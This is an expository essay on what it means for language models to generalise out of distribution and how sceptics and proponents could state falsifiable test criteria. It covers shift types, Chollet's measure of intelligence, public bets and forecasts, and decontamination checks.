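# Criteria for tests that would show language models generalise out of distribution

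## What it means for a language model to generalise out of distribution

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a system to do well on examples that differ in kind from those it learned from. Sceptics say that large language models succeed only on examples similar to their training data, while proponents say that larger models or better ways of using them can overcome the failures. Testing either claim requires knowing what a model learned from and how the test items differ from it, which is difficult when the training data include much of the internet.

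### What a model learns from

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, typically billions of numbers, which are adjusted during training. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. A program goes through web pages, books and computer code, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely. The pretrained model continues text well but is awkward to use, so developers fine-tune it by repeating the procedure on a much smaller collection of prompts with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

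Unlike most developers, the Allen Institute for AI discloses what goes into each stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, then training on another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. The team put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for the later stages. Those were fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning (learning from pairs of a better and a worse answer), and reinforcement learning, much of it using programs that check the answer.

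The later collections are tiny by comparison. For the predecessor model, OLMo 2, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) gives 939,000 samples for fine-tuning, 378,000 for preference tuning and 29,900 for reinforcement learning. But these samples train the model directly on the behaviour that tests measure. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of OLMo 2, fine-tuning counted errors only in the assistant's turns, and the reward in reinforcement learning was ten times the score from a checking program.

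For this reason the *training distribution* has to mean the range and frequency of the examples a model learned from at every stage. Someone who searched only the pretraining text could miss arithmetic that the model was trained on later. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that the post-training data of SmolLM3, a small open model, include synthetic questions derived from the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. Reinforcement learning is even harder to search, because the developer supplies problems and a checker while the model generates the text it learns from.

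### An example with sums

Suppose a small model has learned addition only from decimal sums of two numbers of up to three digits. There are a million such sums. If the experimenter holds back a random thousand from training and tests the model on them, the test sums are new to the model but *in-distribution*, because they have the same range and frequencies as the training sums. A good score rules out a model that merely stored its answers, but doesn't show how the model would handle longer numbers.

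One test gives the model four-digit sums, which follow the same rule of addition but are longer than anything in training. Another returns to short numbers but changes the rule by asking for the sums in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine. In base 10, 27 + 45 is 72, but in base 9 it is 73, because 7 and 5 make one nine and three over. Both tests are *out of distribution* (OOD), which means that their items differ from the training distribution in a stated respect, called the *distribution shift*. A model may well pass one test and fail the other. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) compared results across several OOD test sets and found no overall pattern linking success on one to success on another.

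The shift also has to matter for each item. If no column of a sum reaches nine, the answer has the same digits in base 9 and base 10. This holds for about a quarter of two-digit sums written without the digit 9, and a model that ignored the change of base would get those right.

Researchers have run the length test on addition. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), models learn binary addition on numbers of fewer than 20 digits and are tested on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. An answer counts only if every digit is right. Ordinary transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, do poorly on this task unless the input marks each digit's position. *Position as Probability* (2025) cites an experiment in which models trained on sums of up to 40 digits scored 99% on 100-digit sums with one way of encoding position and 0%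 with others. The distribution shift was the same in each case, so a model will not necessarily fail on an item because it is OOD.

### Kinds of shift in notation

Let *x* be an input and *y* its correct output. In training, p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability that *y* is the correct output for *x*. Their product, p(x)p(y|x), describes the full training distribution. The same quantities in the test are written with q instead of p.

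In a *covariate shift*, q(x) ≠ p(x) while q(y|x) = p(y|x). The frequency of the inputs changes, but the task stays the same. For example, a model might be trained on mostly one-digit sums and a few three-digit ones, then tested only on three-digit sums.

In a *concept shift*, q(x) = p(x) but q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x), so the same input now has a different correct output. An example is marking answers to 27 + 45 in base 9 without telling the model. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a similar dataset, with arithmetic and algebra problems rewritten in base nine as an unstated convention. This would be unfair as a surprise test, because the model can't tell from the question which answer is wanted. The usual remedy is to name the base in the prompt, but this also changes the input. "27 + 45 in base 9" is a different string from "27 + 45", so their answers no longer conflict. Hupkes, Giulianelli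 and colleagues (2022) point out in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that adding such an indicator can turn a change in p(y|x) into a covariate shift. Many tests that people describe as "changing the rules" are formally tests on unusual inputs.

Papers differ in what they mean by "label shift". Hupkes and colleagues use it for a change in p(y|x), whereas *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls that "concept shift" and uses "label shift" for a change in p(y), the frequency of each output. Stating which quantity changes is safer than relying on the name.

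Four-digit sums are a harder case because they lie outside the *support* of the training data, roughly the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce. More exactly, a point belongs to the support if every open region around it has positive probability. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) show that the training distribution does not determine p(y|x) outside the support, so the usual measure of how far the rule has changed can take any value there. For example, a rule that adds correctly when both numbers are at most 999 and returns zero otherwise fits every training example as well as addition does. Addition is the right generalisation only because the experimenter intends it, and a fair test needs some reason to expect the model to learn it. Chen and Xia fix the measure by matching test inputs with nearby training inputs and comparing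 the answers within each pair. This requires choosing a distance between inputs.

### The taxonomy of Hupkes and colleagues

Notation alone does not fully describe a test. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers with 619 generalisation experiments and sorted them along five axes:

- the motivation, which may be practical, cognitive (does the model generalise as people do?), intrinsic (did it learn the intended task?) or a concern for fairness;
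- the type of generalisation: to new combinations of known parts, new grammatical structures, tasks, languages or domains, or to data without the accidental regularities of the training set;
- the type of shift, in the terms just given;
- the source of the shift, which runs from naturally different collections of text to fully generated data;
- the locus, meaning the stages between which the shift occurs, such as pretraining and test.

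The test with four-digit sums uses fully generated data, and the locus of its shift is between training and test data. If a researcher gives the same sums to a commercial chatbot, the locus is between pretraining and test data, and nobody outside the company can check that there is a shift. Hupkes and colleagues call such cases "assumed shift". They found that these cases made up a growing share of the literature, which they attributed mainly to training corpora that were getting larger and were often unpublished.

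### Why the term fits internet-scale models badly

A test item can be far from the usual case and still common in training, so a single label of "OOD" conflates distance from the usual case with rarity in training. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and three other models of the time add two-digit numbers in several bases. Every model did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10, probably because programmers often write about bases 8 and 16. The paper acknowledges that base-9 addition is not a new idea and that the researchers could not guarantee it was absent from the training data. For altered guitar tunings, by contrast, accuracy generally fell with distance from the standard tuning, apart from one popular alternative.

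Current models are much stronger, though they still struggle with unusual bases. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on addition and multiplication in bases 10 and 7, using numbers of one to ten digits and allowing up to 32 attempts at each problem. The models solved every base-10 addition problem. Base-7 multiplication was the hardest combination, with 40% of problems unsolved on average.

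One response is to use a model whose training data are fully known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 and presumably free of spelling mistakes, and then introduces typos into a chosen share of the words. The typos are new to this model and the experimenters control the size of the shift, but the result concerns a toy model.

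Knowing all of a model's training data does not settle which tests are out of distribution (OOD). Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written backwards. Models trained only on this task did not generalise to longer numbers. When the same model also learned a related task, such as subtraction, on numbers of up to 32 digits, its addition often extended towards that length, though results varied between training runs. Training it to copy out one of the two long numbers did not help. For the model that also learned subtraction, a 30-digit sum is OOD if only the addition examples count, but not if the lengths of all the numbers in its training data count. A model trained on internet-scale data has seen countless related tasks, few of which anyone could list.

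Because language models are trained in stages, *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines OOD separately for each stage. An input is OOD for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. A coding request in an odd format may be likely under the pretraining data but unlikely under the fine-tuning data, and a model that failed on it would have the knowledge it needed but fail to follow the instructions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. Any of these can shift while the underlying problems stay the same.

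Being OOD is also a matter of degree. "Outside" has a meaning only relative to some larger set, which the speaker can choose freely. A four-digit sum is outside the training distribution of a model that saw only three-digit sums, and so is a proof in a branch of mathematics that nobody has invented yet. Someone who says that language models cannot leave their training distribution may mean cases like the proof, and a critic may answer with an example like the sum. A usable claim therefore states how the test inputs differ from the training data and by how much.

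### Four ways to improve a score

Suppose a model fails the base-9 test and a later attempt succeeds. What has generalised depends on what changed in between.

*Scaling* means using more parameters, training data or computing power without changing the method. A scaled-up model may do better on a test because it generalises better outside its training distribution, or because more data has brought the test items, or items much like them, inside that distribution. A study by Cai and colleagues suggests that the first can happen. They fine-tuned successive snapshots of one pretrained model on short backwards sums, which it could not do beforehand, and the later snapshots did better on longer ones. The model had apparently learned something reusable from general text.

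A *scaffold*, or *harness*, is the software around a model that sets its prompts, memory and tools. If the model uses a calculator tool to do a sum, a correct answer shows only that the model can recognise a sum and call the tool. Wang and colleagues argue that outside resources let a system handle inputs that no practical adjustment of the parameters would cover. Their claim is about the whole system, and a scaffold may also contain its programmer's own solution to the task, so one has to ask which part of the system generalised.

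*Decoding* is the procedure that turns a model's next-token probabilities into text, for instance by always taking the most likely token or by sampling at random. Changing it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model could already produce any correct answer that appears, though perhaps with very low probability. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied models that fine-tuning had made more accurate on the first attempt but less likely to find a solution in any of many attempts. Forcing more variety at the start of the response recovered part of the loss, and they conclude that training had suppressed the missing solutions without erasing them. A test's designer therefore has to decide whether the claim is about what a model usually does or what it can be made to do.

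A *verifier* is a program or person that checks a proposed answer from outside the model. It works well with extra *test-time compute*, which is computing power spent while answering, for example on long reasoning or many attempts. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, one small model got 8% of three-digit base-7 additions right on the first attempt and 98% right at least once in 32 attempts. Blind guessing would do far worse, because such a sum has nearly 600 possible values and 32 guesses would include the right one about one time in ten at best. On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, the same model got no correct answer in 32 attempts, so no verifier could have helped. Even when one of the 32 answers is correct, a verifier has to pick it out, and a program that can check a base-7 sum can usually compute it, so the model contributes little. The model contributes more where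 checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

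## Stating the claim: what sceptics and proponents have said would change their minds

A test can settle the dispute over language models only if both sides have made claims that some result would contradict. Several well-known sceptics and proponents have written down what would change their minds. Some named a score and a deadline, but others chose wording that almost no result would contradict.

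### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The most detailed sceptical position comes from François Chollet, then at Google, whose *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. A person who plays chess well must have learned to play, so their skill shows a general ability to learn, but a chess program may owe its skill to its programmers or to far more practice than any person could get. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and its experience into skill at tasks that require it to generalise.

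Chollet also distinguishes between two meanings of "new". *System-centric generalisation* is handling situations the system has not met before, while *developer-aware generalisation* is handling situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. Suppose the programmer of an addition model knows a base-9 test is coming and adds a rule for carrying at nine. The test sums are still new to the model, but the programmer has done the generalising. Chollet's historical example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests because its author had worked out a method and coded it.

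He then describes four degrees of generalisation:

- none, where nothing about the task is uncertain, as with a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every position;
- local generalisation, or robustness, where a system handles new examples from a known distribution, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs;
- broad generalisation, or flexibility, where it handles a wide category of related tasks, including situations its developers could not foresee, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen;
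- extreme generalisation, where it handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly other intelligent species.

Chollet wants test tasks to be unknown to both the system and its developers. A benchmark therefore loses value when its creators publish it, because developers can then prepare for its tasks.

### The formula for generalisation difficulty

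Chollet's measure of how much generalisation a task requires uses *algorithmic complexity*. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a string s, and H(s|t) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it gets another string t for free. If t contains most of what is needed to produce s, then H(s|t) is small. The generalisation difficulty of a task is

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

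where *Sol* is the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill in the test, and *TrainSol* is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. If Sol is 1,000 bits long and it takes 200 bits of instructions to turn TrainSol into Sol, the difficulty is 0.2. (Chollet's text calls this the fraction of Sol that TrainSol "explains", but the formula gives the fraction left unexplained.)

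In the addition tests described earlier, the shortest program that gets every three-digit sum right presumably adds numbers of any length. It needs no changes for four-digit sums, so the formula gives them a generalisation difficulty of about zero, yet ordinary transformers often fail at longer sums. The formula measures how far an ideal solution has to change, which may have little to do with how hard the task is for a particular kind of model. For base-9 addition the difficulty is above zero but still small, since the program only has to carry at nine instead of ten.

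The difficulty is higher when the shortest program that fits the training data does badly on the test. In Chollet's example, a classifier learns that the point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "true if greater than zero" fits both but mislabels the test point −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

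The developer-aware version adds the system's initial state, IS₀, to what comes for free:

GD(developer-aware) = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

If the initial system already contains part of the solution, the missing 200 bits might shrink to 50 and the difficulty to 0.05. This version goes into Chollet's measure of intelligence. For each task, the measure is roughly

skill × developer-aware difficulty / (priors + experience)

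averaged over the possible courses of training, and then over tasks, with more weight on tasks that the evaluator values. *Priors* are the fraction of the solution that the initial system already supplies. *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, on the same scale. Take two systems that reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.05 and priors of 0.3. If one needed experience of 0.5 and the other only 0.2, the fractions come to 0.0625 and 0.1, so the second system scores higher.

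No one can compute algorithmic complexity exactly in general, so Chollet suggests using a computable approximation. A pretrained language model also starts a test with what it has learned already in its parameters, so its whole training counts as part of the initial system. Outsiders who don't know the training data can't estimate the model's priors or the developer-aware difficulty. So although *On the Measure of Intelligence* explains what a sceptic means by generalisation, no one can calculate the result for a commercial model and use it to show that the sceptic is wrong. People can also reject the definition of intelligence itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about it, accepts skill-acquisition efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet presents the definition as a useful one among many possible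 ones.

### What Chollet would accept as evidence

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1, as a practical test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules draw on what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, which he thinks people have by age four.

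In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of Zapier, launched a competition with $500,000 for the first team to score 85%, about the average that Chollet reported for people. At the launch, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* whether a language model scoring 80% within a year would show that such models were on track to artificial general intelligence. Chollet doubted that a model would reach that score and said that if one did, "you would also have to look at how this was achieved". He said he would change his mind if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to a task truly new relative to its training data.

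Chollet thought it was legitimate to give the model a code interpreter and some training to supply core knowledge, but cheating to generate millions of ARC-like puzzles in the hope of covering the test. He had mixed feelings about the best language-model entry of the time, a small model by Jack Cole that scored about 35%. Cole had trained it on millions of generated puzzles, but he also fine-tuned it on each test puzzle as it came up, which Chollet regarded as real adaptation. Chollet said the score would drop to 1 or 2% without that step.

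Chollet's position is falsifiable, and he described in advance much of the evidence that would refute it. But he did not put a number on "critical mass" or say how much ARC-like training would be too much.

Patel also asked why novelty should matter if a model has seen nearly everything. Chollet answered that the world keeps changing, so no training set can cover everything a system will meet. He agreed that more training makes models more skilful and useful, but denied that it makes them more intelligent. Showing that models can do most office work would therefore not by itself contradict him.

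### Marcus's bet with Brundage

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, puts more weight on reliability in open-ended use. He could hardly have lost some of his earlier challenges. Before GPT-4 was released, he offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander that he and a colleague could find many failures in its physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of using it. Alexander declined in *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* because he expected them to succeed. Since both men predicted the same result, the bet could not have shown whose view was right.

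After the release of GPT-5, Marcus wrote in *GPT 5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* that he would have been impressed by a system that went a week without users finding "boatloads of ridiculous errors". A model could meet this standard, but doing so gets harder as more people use the model. If users send ten million requests a day and one in a million produces a ridiculous error, they will find 70 in a week. An error rate on a fixed sample of requests would be a fairer measure.

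His bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, is much better specified. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- four that the pair expect of ordinary adults: following a new film, including when to laugh; answering questions about a new novel; writing engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions; and learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours, then solving original puzzles in it;
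- two at the level of human experts: writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and reliably producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
- four at the limits of human ability: Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays, Nobel-calibre discoveries, and the conversion of arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both men have also promised to donate their own amount whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities. The odds are therefore weaker evidence of their beliefs than they would be in an ordinary bet, where Brundage would need to be about 91% confident to break even.

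The terms allow modest resources for each task, with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work as a guide. Developers may tailor a system somewhat to a task, but may not use ten completely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage will agree on a panel of judges, who have to decide whether each task is feasible by the deadline, even if nobody has tried it. The judges can take months and consult whomever they like.

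A later amendment defined "arbitrary" proofs as 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all resting on existing libraries of computer-checkable mathematics or needing only limited extra reading. The AI has to convert all 20. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would pass this test only about 36% of the time.

The bet will have a clear loser, but a win for Brundage would show much more about generalisation than a loss. Marcus and Brundage agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. However, any eight tasks must include at least two of the hardest four, so Brundage would lose even if a system generalised as well as most people do. Only the video-game task directly tests unfamiliar rules. The film task uses a new film, but a model has already learned from descriptions of thousands of others.

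The bet still has a year to run. When 54 forecasters had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, they gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Marcus (2025) predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He later counted this as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, and added that perhaps no system had solved any. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI forecasts each year, agreed in *2025 in AI predictions* that the prediction was correct, though she thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. Both grades apply to the systems of 2025.

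### "Straightforward modifications"

Proponents have also said what would count against their view. *Are LLMs general reasoners?*, a short note by a proponent working on a project for AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, lists several failures of language models. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons share three fish equally, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. When the question is changed to describe two separate father-and-son pairs and four fish, models may still give the original answer. The author would be surprised, and would change their mind, if "straightforward modifications do not significantly increase performance on similar tasks". By this they mean scaling, scaffolding, changes such as decoding, and combinations of these.

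"Significantly" might mean by a statistically significant amount or by a large amount. If a model gets 50% on one set of 1,000 problems and a modified model gets 55% on another, the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the modified model still fails almost half the time. With 100 problems in each set, the same difference could easily be due to chance. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the score but adds only one percentage point.

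"Similar tasks" is just as open to interpretation. For a model that fails at base-9 addition, similar tasks might be other base-9 sums, sums in base 11, multiplication in base 9, or any problem in which a familiar rule has changed. A few hundred training examples may be enough for the model to solve other base-9 sums. A proponent who uses the narrowest reading and a sceptic who uses the widest could both claim that the same scores support their view.

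The larger difficulty is that no finite number of failed attempts can refute the proponent's claim that some modification will work, because there is always another combination to try. Failed attempts could refute it only if the two sides fixed the list of modifications and the budget beforehand. And if a programmer's solution to the task counts as scaffolding, some modification is nearly certain to work. A December 2024 addition to the note mentions o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as an update on this criterion, but gives no score or task.

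The note's author would also change their mind if someone demonstrated a theoretical limit on how well transformers generalise out of distribution, and today's research field made no significant progress against it in about a decade of effort. It is unclear what kind of limit would count. Chen and Xia's result that training data do not determine the right answers outside their support applies to every learner, so it isn't a limit specific to transformers. Results about what a transformer could compute in principle don't settle the matter either. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay by the pseudonymous researcher eggsyntax, notes that a transformer that writes out its steps can in theory carry out general reasoning, but that training a model to predict text may not produce that ability.

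### Eggsyntax's forecasts

Eggsyntax's June 2024 essay went further than most by giving five numerical forecasts. It defined general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking that also works in novel situations. Eggsyntax found the most persuasive evidence against it in language models to be their failures at scheduling, ARC, and Blocksworld, a planning problem about rearranging coloured blocks. In November 2024, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* revised the forecasts.

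| Forecast | June 2024 | November 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models keep improving at Blocksworld and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% | Eggsyntax counted it as true |
| A language model on its own reaches 85% on ARC before a hybrid system does | 10% | 20% | A model has passed 85%, but whether it was "on its own" is open to argument |
| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4), with Python and a simple loop, reaches 85% | 60% | 75% | Not graded in the author's review |
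| The generation after that (GPT-6, Claude 5) does so | 75% | 90% | Not graded in the author's review |
| The current architecture, with tools, becomes able to do original AI research | 65% | 80% | No agreed criterion |

The main reason for the revision was o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It scored 97.8% on ordinary Blocksworld, where the previous best was 57.6%. On an obfuscated version, which replaces the familiar words with unrelated or random ones, it scored 52.8%, where the previous best was 4.3%. The second gain is more interesting because familiar wording could not have helped. Even so, o1-preview scored 45 points lower on the obfuscated version, although only the words had changed.

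These results fit the first forecast only loosely. The forecast was that language models would improve "as they scale", but o1-preview was trained in a new way and used much more test-time compute. Eggsyntax acknowledged that the comparison with earlier models was not quite like for like, but thought this made no difference to whether language models can reason at all. That is fair for the broad question, but the difference matters for the forecast, because the improvement did not come from scaling alone.

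The forecasts about future generations have a similar weakness. In a footnote, eggsyntax assumes that each generation uses more computing power than the last by about the same factor as GPT-4 did over GPT-3. Companies choose the names of their models, so a product called GPT-5 might not meet this condition. Another footnote is a good example of precision. The result depends on how much computing a person is willing to pay for, so eggsyntax allowed at most 10,000 model calls per problem.

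On the fifth forecast, eggsyntax admitted it was barely possible to operationalise and declined to bet either way at 65%. By November the company Sakana was already claiming to have automated original research with existing models, a claim eggsyntax thought overblown. Without a judge or a standard, each reader could decide for themselves whether the forecast had come true.

Even a well-defined probability needs a scoring rule, since no single outcome can refute a forecast of 75%. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 75% forecast scores 0.06 if the event happens and 0.56 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

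In a review 18 months after the original essay, eggsyntax wrote that essentially all of the essay's most compelling sceptical evidence had stopped holding for leading models within four months. The review mentions that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 85% on the original ARC without much notice, but it was not eligible for the prize because it was a closed model. On *General Reasoning in LLMs*, the page that collects the series, eggsyntax considers the question answered and gives an 85% chance that language models will contribute meaningfully to AI research if progress continues as expected, for example without a shortage of data or computing power. This condition needs its own definition, because otherwise anyone could excuse a failed forecast by saying the condition was not met.

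### The dispute over moving goalposts

In the review, eggsyntax also accuses sceptics of "a fair amount of goalpost-moving". This complaint is an old one in AI. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who observed that whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, critics replied that it was not really thinking. According to eggsyntax, some people argued as recently as 2020 that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Marcus criticised GPT-2's errors and said it was time to invest in different approaches. In *My Bet*, Alexander responded by betting that larger models would fix such errors.

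Chollet replies that the critics were partly right, because a chess program shows the intelligence of its programmers. He also argues that passing a test can expose a flaw in it, and told Patel that if there was an easy way to hack ARC, the prize would reveal it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found invalid questions in well-known benchmarks, from 2% in the mathematics part of MMLU, a broad exam for language models, to 42% in GSM8K. A model that reasons correctly loses the mark when the answer key is wrong, and one that matches the wrong key may well have seen it before.

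Almost any success can be explained away like this afterwards, so it helps to check what the sceptic said before the result. Chollet does reasonably well on this check. In June 2024 he had already named the kind of training he would regard as cheating, and had said that ARC was imperfect and had some redundant puzzles. He had also said that a solution without brute force would probably be a huge milestone, though not necessarily AGI.

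In 2019 Chollet presented ARC as a fair way to compare the general intelligence of machines and people. In January 2025, in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he conceded that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1 "exhibits non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but added that passing was little indication of how close the system was to human intelligence. The test had not changed in between, so proponents have some reason to complain.

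Sceptics can also move the goalposts by changing which systems the claim covers. One paper reporting the o1-preview results came from researchers around Subbarao Kambhampati, a longstanding sceptic about planning by language models. Its title says that LLMs "still can't plan" and asks whether "LRMs" (large reasoning models) can. Under that division, a success by o1-preview does not count against the claim about LLMs. Eggsyntax described having to hold back from jumping up and down and yelling about this distinction. The new training gives it a technical basis, but the older claim would have been clearer with a statement of which changes to a language model would make it a different kind of system.

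Marcus's reaction to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, raises the same question. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus as writing that reports suggested a genuine advance. Marcus also felt vindicated because the system builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world, an approach he had advocated for nearly a decade. A proponent could instead count it as a language model with better help. Marcus's bet with Brundage avoids this argument because it covers AI systems of any design.

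Some proponents have stated no criteria for their claims. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, test or threshold.

The proponents' record of overturned predictions is also somewhat weaker evidence than it seems. Eggsyntax observes that when sceptics name a missing ability, the next generation of models usually has it. Better generalisation would produce that pattern, but so would developers who read about a failure and train their models to fix it. Chollet similarly told Patel that the public ARC puzzles are on GitHub, and that companies train their models on GitHub.

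### The parts of a usable claim

A claim can be proved wrong only if it specifies a task and a threshold. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares two forecasts of AGI. The *State of AI Report*, an annual industry survey, predicts only "AGI 2027". The forecasting panel LEAP defines AGI as outperforming the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost, and its median date is 2050. Only LEAP's forecast could be graded. The *State of AI Report* does have a sensible rule for grading its own past predictions: a prediction with several conditions is correct only if all of them are met.

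Small details of a threshold can decide the result. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession won't count. One task in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* requires a system to unload a dishwasher and stack the dishes in a cabinet without breaking any, in less than 120% of the average human time.

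The claim also needs a resource limit, because more computing can often raise a score. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* recommends always reporting accuracy together with cost and calls accuracy scores alone "marketing, not science". The claim should separately state what help is permitted, since a cheap calculator can change the meaning of a result more than a large computing budget. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gives AI a 5% chance of writing a publishable article from supplied data by the end of 2026, and specifies that the AI may receive two rounds of comments.

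The claim also needs a date and a judge. Epoch AI's forecast requires the article to be good enough that the forecaster would want to use it, so the forecaster is also the judge. This is fine for a personal prediction but awkward between opponents. Finally, each side should write down what it will concede if it loses. Otherwise, the loser can accept the score but deny that it bears on their view.

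The "straightforward modifications" criterion could be rewritten as follows. The numbers are only illustrative, and real opponents would negotiate them.

| Part | Original wording | A version that can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "similar tasks" | Multiply two seven-digit numbers in bases 7, 11 and 13, with the base named in the prompt. There are 500 new problems per base, and every digit must be right |
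| Threshold | "significantly increase" | A model that starts below 20% in each base reaches at least 80% in all three |
| Resource limit | None | One answer per problem, using at most 50,000 tokens |
| Permitted help | Scaling, scaffolding, decoding or any combination | A larger model of the same family, general instructions, a notepad and any decoding method. No calculator, no running of code, no instructions specific to these bases and no training on arithmetic in them |
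| Date | None | 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | The author | A researcher chosen by both sides, who writes the problems after the developers have submitted the final system |
| If the system passes | Not stated | The sceptic concedes that this failure was not a fundamental limit of language models |
| If it doesn't | The author would "update" | The proponent concedes that these modifications did not fix this failure within the limits |

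With 500 problems, a measured score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is small next to the required gain of at least 60 points. Testing in three bases makes it harder for a model to pass by preparing for only one. One could object to the ban on running code, since people use calculators too. Opponents who care about the whole system could allow code, but the sceptic would then concede only that a language model can write a multiplication program.

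The ban on relevant training is the hardest condition to enforce. Enforcing it requires a model whose training data are public. Searching those data for the test's numbers would not be enough, because a model can learn multiplication in base 7 from a web page that contains none of them.

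## Showing that the test items are outside the training data

Developers who remove test items from their training data (*decontamination*) mostly search for text that appears in both. This search would miss a web page that teaches base-7 multiplication with different numbers. Checks that compare content rather than wording catch more, but only someone with access to the training data can run them.

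### From matching text to tracing

The simplest check is to search the training data for an exact copy of each test item. This misses a copy if even one word has changed, so developers usually search for shorter overlaps, such as 50 shared characters or a shared *n-gram*, which is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. Short runs like "write a function that returns" occur in thousands of unrelated exercises, while long ones miss a copy that someone has lightly reworded.

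An *embedding search* can find rewordings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when the vectors u and v point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high value may mean only that two texts share a topic, as a base-7 problem does with an essay on the history of number systems. A person or a language model therefore has to judge whether the closest matches give away the test item.

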